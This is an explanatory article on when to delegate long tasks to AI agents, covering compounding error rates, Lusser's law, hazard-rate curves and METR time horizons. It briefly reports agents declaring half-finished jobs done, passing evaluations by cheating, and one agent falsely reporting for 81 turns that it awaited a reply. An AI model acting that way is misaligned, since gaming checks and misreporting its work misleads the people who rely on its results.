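# When to delegate a multi-step task to an AI agent: compounding errors, checkpoints and thresholds

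## How small error rates add up over a long task

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, opening files or using a website. Delegating a task to an agent means giving it the goal and letting it choose the actions. Whether to delegate depends on how often the agent gets the whole task right, how serious a failure would be, and how much someone checks the work along the way. Task length matters a great deal because an agent that rarely errs on any one action can still fail most long tasks.

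When a person asks a model a question, the model gives one answer, and the person reads it and decides what happens next. An agent works in a loop in which the model acts, the software around it (the harness) returns the result, and the model picks its next action based on everything so far. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers on long agent tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between start and completion. Over a long horizon, nobody may check the work until the end, and everything after an early mistake builds on it. The survey describes models that can solve research-grade reasoning problems in one pass but still lose track of an earlier decision in a task of several hours, or declare a half-finished job done.

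Suppose a small company wants an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices each month, a job that takes a bookkeeper four hours and costs $200. The agent has to match each invoice to an order and a delivery, look up past payments, correct discrepancies and calculate what the company still owes each supplier. We can count this as 100 steps, where a step is one action or decision that later work depends on. If the agent records a credit note as an invoice at step 12, that supplier's balance will be wrong from then on, and so will the final total.

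### The product rule

Let r, the per-step reliability, be the chance that the agent does a step correctly given that it did the earlier ones correctly. The chance that it gets the first two steps right is r × r, and each further step multiplies the result by r again. Over n steps the end-to-end success rate S, the chance that the whole task comes out right, is therefore

S = r^n

For the invoice job with r = 0.99, S is 0.99^100, or 37%. The agent makes one error per job on average, but the number varies from job to job. If the error rate stays at 1% throughout, 37% of jobs contain no error, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more.

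| Per-step reliability (r) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The figure of 37% appears twice because, when errors are rare, S depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n × (1 − r). When that number is one, S is close to 1/e, or about 37%. If the error rate per step falls to a tenth, a task can be ten times as long with about the same success rate.

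Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula round and gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate:

n = ln S / ln r

With r = 0.99, an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task of 69 steps (−0.693 divided by −0.01005), an 80% chance on one of 22 steps, and a 95% chance on one of 5. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires shortening the task by about two thirds or finding a better agent. For the full invoice job, an 80% chance of success would require an r of about 0.9978, or one error in roughly 450 steps.

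### What the rule assumes

The formula makes three assumptions that don't hold in everyday life: the task needs every step, errors are independent, and no one corrects an error after it happens.

Some of an agent's steps back each other up, so only one of them has to succeed. For example, an agent that looks up a supplier's address in two places needs only one lookup to work, provided it can tell which one did. Its chance of getting the address is then higher than the reliability of either lookup. Multiplying the two reliabilities would instead give the chance that both lookups work, which the task doesn't require.

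Using the average success rate for every step and multiplying assumes that errors are independent, but one mistake can cause many errors. Suppose that 100 runs of the invoice job contain 10,000 steps and 100 of them are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the errors fall at random, about 63 runs contain at least one error and 37 have none. But if the agent misread the date format in a single run and got all 100 of its steps wrong, the other 99 runs have no errors. PTC's *Product Rule*, a reference page for reliability engineers, gives the simplest version of this: two parts in series that always fail together are as reliable as one part, so their combined reliability is R, not the R² that the formula gives. Multiplying is still correct if each r is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. It can go wrong when someone uses the average error rate from many runs for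 every step.

The product rule doesn't account for repair. A driver who misses a turning and goes round the block loses two minutes but still arrives, and the rule would count that journey as a failure.

Agents' measured success rates differ from r^n, as expected, since its assumptions can fail in many ways. The rule is still the right starting point because each difference then points to a specific cause: some steps were unnecessary, the errors came in clusters, or something caught them.

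### Lusser's law and the size of a step

Engineers applied this arithmetic to machines long before anyone applied it to language models. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. The first ten V-1s all failed, although their builders had taken great care over the quality of the parts. Robert Lusser, described there as a mathematician called in as a consultant, explained the failures. If a system functions only when all its components function, its reliability is the product of theirs, so a missile made of many reliable parts can still be unreliable. This result became known as Lusser's law, or the product law for components in series.

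Lusser concluded from it that people could never go to the moon, because there was too much to go wrong. He said so in a mid-1950s interview with the journalist Reid Collins, who recounts it in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*. Lusser then ran the reliability section at Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama. He died in January 1969, a few months before the first landing. His multiplication was correct, but he could not use it to predict how reliable the parts might become, or how many of them a designer could do without.

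Carhart's *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (1952), a paper for a meeting of aeronautical engineers, describes both of those escapes. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. Piloted aircraft do better partly because they carry standby equipment and a copilot. If a missile has two guidance systems, each with a one-in-four chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in sixteen, so the reliability of its guidance rises from 75% to 94% without better components. The V-2 rocket, with some 30,000 parts, was 75 or 80% reliable in combat. If every part had been essential, each could have failed only about once in 100,000 flights.

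Carhart also gives an example that applies directly to agents. If you divide a missile that fails 5% of the time into five major components, each may fail 1% of the time. If you divide the same missile into 50 smaller components, each may fail only 0.1% of the time, even though only the list of parts has changed.

The same is true of the invoice job. If an agent completes it 37% of the time, its per-step error rate is 1% when the job is divided into 100 steps, 4.9% when it is divided into 20 larger steps ("reconcile this supplier"), and 0.5% when it is divided into 200 smaller ones ("read this line", "compare these two amounts"). A per-step error rate is therefore meaningful only if the step is defined, and r and n must come from the same division of the job. An advertised "99% per step" implies an 82% chance of completing the invoice job if it refers to the 20 large steps, but only 13% if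 it refers to the 200 small ones.

### LeCun's argument and the reply

The best-known use of the product rule in AI treats each token as a step. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that language models of this type are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. He showed the same slide at Harvard the next year, in LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*. By a seminar at New York University in September 2025, he was presenting the formula with the added words "assuming independence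 of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula rests on the claim that a model learns from text people wrote, which seldom contains the model's own kind of mistake. One defender of the argument, whom *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes at length, gives the example of a chatbot that is writing up a chess game and wrongly says the queen has been captured. The chatbot continues as though this were true, in a situation unlike anything in a chess book, and the moves get steadily worse. On this view, halving the error rate would be a great achievement but would only double the length of text the model can keep coherent.

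Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct text falls to one half at about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1% per token, and at about 700 if it is 0.1%. At 1%, a 700-token text, or about a page, would be fully correct less than once in a thousand attempts. Language models clearly do better than that. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula fails because it treats all tokens alike. In the studies they draw on, only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context; the rest follow from grammar and the preceding text, and models hardly ever get them wrong. If a 1,000-token answer contains 50 tokens that matter, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are safe, it has a 60% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% under the uniform formula. Their model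 is a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark, but it suggests estimating n by counting decisions and ignoring the words in between.

The more direct reply is that models can notice and correct their mistakes, as the writer Gwern argued in 2023 in an exchange reproduced in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. A model that writes out its reasoning may reach a wrong answer, reconsider it and correct it. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which couldn't happen if every mistake were final.

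Miranda proposes a model in which an agent is either on track or off track, with some chance of recovering at each step. If an agent on track has a 1% chance per step of going wrong, and an agent off track has a 10% chance per step of finding and undoing its error, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, and stays there however long the task runs. Even a 1% chance of recovery per step gives the agent a 57% chance of being on track after 100 steps, compared with 37% without recovery. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test against real systems that have a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs.

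Experiments only partly support the reply. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' worked solutions to mathematics problems and had the models continue. Every model, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, recovered some of the time, but all except the reasoning model R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. It also seems to matter whose mistake it is. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) tries to explain why models reliably fix an error when a prompt attributes it to someone else but leave the identical error alone in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89%, so models are often able to find the error but nothing prompts them to do so.

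Uncorrected errors may also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) outlines a model in which each error left in the text slightly raises the chance of another. If the error rate starts at 1% and each past error adds an illustrative one percentage point, the expected rate at step 100 would be 2.7%. The paper does not fit the size of this increase to data. The effect makes no difference to a task that a single error ruins, because the first error has already ruined it. It matters for an agent that repairs its work, because the agent has to correct more errors as the task goes on.

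LeCun has since left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own company. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he still held that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. The formula cannot settle that question. Someone with invoices to reconcile needs to know which errors leave signs the agent can notice. If the agent transposes two digits and a column no longer balances, it has a reason to check its work. If it books a payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, the grand total still agrees, so the agent may have no reason to check. The error must also be repairable, and once the company has paid the wrong supplier, finding the mistake does not bring the money back.

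## How the chance of failure grows with task length

The product rule uses the same r at every step, so it assumes that an agent is as likely to fail at step 90 as at step 5. This holds only if the agent's hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines run. An agent "survives" until it makes an error that spoils the result.

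A hazard rate can stay constant, fall or rise. A radioactive atom's hazard is constant, because its chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. A newborn baby's hazard falls, because the first days of life are the most dangerous. A car part's hazard rises as it wears out. An AI agent's hazard could follow any of these patterns. It is constant if every invoice carries the same small risk. It falls if the main danger is that the agent misunderstands the job at the outset, because an agent that has handled thirty invoices correctly has probably understood it. It rises if the agent loses track of things as its record of the job grows.

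An agent's success rate at one task length is not enough to predict its rate at another. Three agents could each complete 37% of four-hour jobs and still differ widely on ten-minute and forty-hour jobs.

### The half-life model

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR uses the results to estimate each agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

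The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that a constant hazard explains METR's results. On his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive sample, and its 50% horizon, T_50, is its half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T_50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do a one-day task can't be assumed to do a two-day task as reliably.

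The invoice job has 100 steps and takes a bookkeeper four hours, or 2.4 minutes a step. With r = 0.99, the agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, so its half-life is about 2 hours 45 minutes. It would complete 61% of two-hour jobs of the same kind, 37% of four-hour jobs and 13% of eight-hour jobs. The product rule gives the same results, but measuring length in time means nobody has to decide what counts as a step. An hour's work carries the same risk whether one treats it as a single task, six ten-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks.

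The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, compared with a predicted 0.32, a difference Ord judged to be within the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

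People fit the constant-hazard model less well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may correct their mistakes, or that the human curve may average together people of different ability.

### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change. He had in mind a puzzle from biology called Peto's paradox: a blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person, and lives longer, but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. He wanted to know whether larger AI models show anything similar on longer tasks. The curve he used, the Weibull, is standard in survival analysis:

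S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour. Doubling the length of a task then lowers the success rate from 50% to 35%, compared with 25% for a constant hazard. Halving the length raises it from 50% to only 63%, compared with 71% for a constant hazard.

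Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a much longer time scale λ, but he found no link between a model's size and its κ. After METR released new data in February, he reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had reached roughly the human value of λ, but their κ was still higher than the human value. He warned that he was estimating two correlated numbers from limited data, and that task length in this data also measures difficulty, since longer tasks tend to be harder.

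Ord changed his mind because every model's κ was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In February 2026 he wrote, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would produce that pattern, but the model's estimated κ was much like that of the other agents.

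METR itself uses neither Ord's curve nor Hamilton's. Its curve is the log-logistic,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls with length. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The hazard of this curve falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and rises then falls if β is greater than 1.

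The data do not clearly favour either curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the log-logistic for seven others, with a slight overall preference for the log-logistic. In a March research note, METR (2026) ran a harder test. It hid a whole family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and used it to predict the hidden results. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. A logistic with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that the data are barely enough to estimate a separate slope for each model, let alone the shape of the tails.

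### What the shape does to a 99% horizon

For success rates between about 20% and 80% the curves nearly coincide, so it makes little difference which one is right. The trouble starts with high reliability. Under the Weibull, an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length T_p, so

p = exp(−(T_p/λ)^κ), and therefore T_p = λ × (−ln p)^(1/κ)

Dividing by the same expression for p = 0.5 removes λ:

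T_p / T_50 = (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

For p = 0.99, the term in brackets is 0.0145. If κ = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. If κ = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67 and the 99% horizon is about 31 seconds.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours | 90 hours |
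| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 31 s | 6 min |

The Weibull and log-logistic columns differ by a factor of about 12 in the last row. This factor depends on κ and β, and Ord puts it at 20 for the curves that Hamilton fitted. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as the more plausible model, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon of these agents.

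Both columns may be unreliable at that end. With the human κ of 0.37, the formula gives a person with a 10-hour horizon a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is too short to do anything. People do sometimes fail at trivial tasks, and METR mentions research that puts the rate at one in 100 to one in 200. A Weibull curve starts at 100% success for the very shortest tasks, so it can only fit these failures with a lower κ. Part of the apparent fall in hazard may therefore come from a small background rate of blunders unrelated to task length.

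Occasional failures on short tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated horizons. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without those failures. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

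Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would skew the result. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest models as getting harder to measure.

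### Easy and hard tasks in one average

All these curves come from a collection of different tasks, most of which the agent attempts at only one length. As Ord pointed out in his original essay, averaging over such a mix can make the hazard seem to fall during a task when it doesn't. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the hazard is constant within each task. The average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages and assumed a constant hazard would predict 8% for the eight-hour tasks from the one-hour rate, and would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes along. The actual rate is higher because nearly all the eight-hour successes are easy tasks.

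Real tasks of similar length differ in how reliably an agent completes them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. A company with a single recurring job may well find that the agent almost always completes it or almost never does.

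Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, and compared this with how long people took. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent's success rate would barely decline across tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range, and someone fitting a survival curve would mistake this for a period of very low hazard.

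Zhao (2026) proved the suspicion correct in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It can also arise from tasks whose hazard rises, if their difficulty varies enough. Data on success against task length therefore cannot show that an agent's hazard falls during a task, however much data there is. Hamilton's finding that κ is below 1 soundly describes METR's collection of tasks, but it does not show how the hazard changes during a run.

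Zhao gets around this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If a task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed at it twice in a row as to succeed once at a task twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so the length at which an agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should be half its ordinary 50% horizon, whatever the mix of tasks. A falling hazard would make it less than half, and a rising hazard more. With a constant hazard, the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. A study by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, measured the four-success horizon on METR's runs and found that it was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, which points towards a rising hazard.

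Zhao's own analysis of METR's two public data releases found no sign of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the hazard appeared to rise for the five most capable models, which include o3 and GPT-5. The newer release is less clear. Five of its leading models allow the strictest comparison, between runs launched at different times, and the hazard again appeared to rise for three of them. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people, rather than estimated, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If the second assumption is wrong, the same results could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs, while the hazard stays constant during a run. Telling these explanations apart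 requires running the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that breed errors

Several experiments have isolated the effect of length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task so simple that length was the only difficulty. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

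All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested this way were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. An agent with a steady 99% accuracy per step would not have reached that point until turn 69. The models' accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of each model's earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did. Larger models handled length well, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record had no errors.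 But greater size did not remove the effect of past errors, which the paper calls self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Self-conditioning starts only after a first error, so it doesn't raise the hazard rate as defined above. The decline that occurred even with an error-free history would raise it, but large models had mostly overcome that decline, at least for 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters more when someone will correct the work afterwards, since the agent may hand over ten errors instead of one.

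Newer kinds of model seem not to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in their record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, and the set-up removes their earlier reasoning, so they think through each turn anew. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, but prompting them to check their own answers helped only partly. Reasoning models could also do far more additions in one turn. Given a long list of words at once, GPT-5 returned the correct total at least 80% of the time for lists of up to 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the product rule, GPT-5's result implies about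 one error in 10,000 additions. This is evidence of how reliable a model can be on a simple step, not on a whole job, because adding numbers is much easier to get right than most office work and a model can do parts of a sum in any order.

Smaller models still show a related fault when they use tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small-model agents that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. It connects this with earlier work showing that the more often a sentence appears in a model's input, the more likely the model is to produce it again. The error message should help the agent, but it arrives in the input with another copy of the failed call.

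*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a rising hazard across a wider set of tasks. The study tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task at lengths from 2 to 32 steps, with more than 10,000 runs in all. In three kinds, the model had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of links, finding each link only by inspecting the previous one. The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026; the commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

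In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the product rule's curve fitted better than a straight line or a cliff. The chain task was the exception in spirit, because several models did perfectly on short chains and then fell apart:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
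| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had a constant hazard, its success rate would fall from 87% at 8 steps to 76% at 16, but it fell to 13%. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and calls this an accelerating hazard. This drop is weaker evidence than the table because it includes steps taken after the first error. Agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, so more runs had already gone wrong by the last third, and average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error never changed.

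Shortening the agent's record hurt performance in this study, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that deleting old turns helped. The difference is probably due to what was deleted. In the adding task, a model needs only the last total, so deleting earlier turns removes only clutter and errors. Mittal's agents lost earlier working that they still needed.

### How seldom agents recover

The ability to recover from errors is the main reason to expect an agent's hazard to fall, or at least to expect the agent to do better than the product rule. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors entered in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.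 Something raised an alarm in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failed runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents correct a mistake and go on to succeed. We can use it to see how early the first errors occur. If an agent has a constant hazard and completes 37% of its runs, half of the failed runs should contain their first error within the first 38% of the work. The midpoint in this sample was 18%, which means either that the risk is concentrated near the start, when the agent is interpreting the task and choosing a plan, or that the tasks were so hard for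 these systems that they would have completed only about 2% of them.

In a survey of the field, Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have outside evidence, such as a test result. They also find that the harness, the software around the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model gets measurably further in a better harness. A hazard rate therefore describes a model and its harness together, so a company that changes either should not expect the old rate to hold.

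### Differences between kinds of task

The hazard also depends on the kind of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks in a controlled way, and collected more than 3,100 runs. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in four settings: using websites, operating a computer through typed commands, querying databases, and controlling a simulated robot. In all four, success held steady or slipped a little at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening on websites, and success on the robot tasks also declined steeply from the start, while the command-line and database tasks held up for longer.

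Part of this difference comes from how the benchmark lengthens tasks. For the computer and database tasks, each extra level adds one to three operations, such as checking a permission or filtering a table. For the web and robot tasks, it adds another whole task, such as buying a pair of headphones online, which takes eight actions. The results therefore don't show that agents tolerate fewer steps on the web than in a database. The sharp drops are harder to explain this way. They resemble what happened in Mittal's chain task, and they mean that good results on short versions of a job may not predict how an agent does on the full version.

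Planning errors and forgetting made up a large share of the failures. In one web task, an agent set a filter for new products but, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the basket. The invoice job could fail in similar ways. It combines database-like lookups with decisions that depend on earlier ones, and an instruction given at the start ("treat this supplier's credit notes separately") might not matter until step 80.

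### What to assume when the shape is unknown

Chen and colleagues leave open whether there can be a general theory that predicts reliability on long tasks. A deployer has to decide anyway. If the company has measured a 37% success rate on the four-hour invoice job, the three shapes give these estimates for shorter and longer jobs of the same kind:

| Length of job | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Rising hazard (κ = 1.5) |
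|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 8 hours | 22% | 13% | 6% |

For a job shorter than the one you measured, the cautious assumption is a falling hazard, because it implies the least improvement. For a longer job, a reasonable starting estimate is to square the success rate for each doubling in length, as with a constant hazard. This estimate is best treated as an upper limit, because the experiments with rising error rates and sudden drops give reason to expect less. The hazard appears to fall in METR's data, which would justify a higher estimate, but this may only reflect a mixture of tasks. If the job is more than twice as long as the one you measured, it is better to test the agent at that length than to rely on a calculation.

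The choice of curve matters less if all you have is a published horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and we generously assume that a figure for software tasks applies to bookkeeping, its chance of completing the four-hour invoice job is 67% with κ = 0.6, 71% on a log-logistic curve with β = 1, and 76% with a constant hazard. That nine-point range is small compared with the spread METR found with GPT-5, which always completed some tasks near its horizon and never completed others of the same length. You would learn more about which kind of task the invoice job is from a few trial runs than from refining the curve. Those runs would not establish 99% reliability, and neither would the curve, since estimates of the task length the same agent can complete with 99% reliability range from half a minute to nine minutes.

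## What length of task current agents finish

A published time horizon summarizes about a thousand test runs in one number. Its usefulness for the invoice job depends on which people METR timed, what kind of work the tasks involved, and whether agents do as well in an office as in a test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was hard to tell from benchmark scores what an AI could do in practice.

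To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and METR used an expert's figure for those.

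METR then connects the model to a harness and tries it on a small practice set to fix failures caused by the set-up. Next, it runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Software and human readers then look for runs where the agent passed by cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score.

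Finally, METR fits its log-logistic curve to each agent's results and reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

### What a horizon means for a job

The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. The agent may finish the task in one hour or keep going for ten. An agent with this horizon also may not be able to do half of all five-hour office jobs, because METR's tasks are mostly technical and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If an agent's horizon were 100 times shorter for bookkeeping than for programming, a five-hour horizon in programming would mean a three-minute horizon in bookkeeping.

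The people METR times also start without any background, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project. The bookkeeper who reconciles the invoices in four hours knows which suppliers send their credit notes late and which discounts the owner agreed over the phone. A freelancer might need eight hours, which is the fairer figure to compare with METR's horizons.

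METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with complete instructions and a program can check the result. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. An agent may write code that passes every test but that the project's owner would refuse to use.

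A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. The invoice job counts as long because an error at step 12 carries through to the final total. If the invoices were independent, the job would be a short task repeated many times, and the agent's reliability on tasks of a few minutes would matter more than its horizon. The company would still need every invoice to be right, so the product rule would apply to the batch.

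### The latest horizons

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. By the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best agent would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered that much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

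The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those take a person. Opus 4.6 also completed so many of the tasks that few remained for finding its limit.

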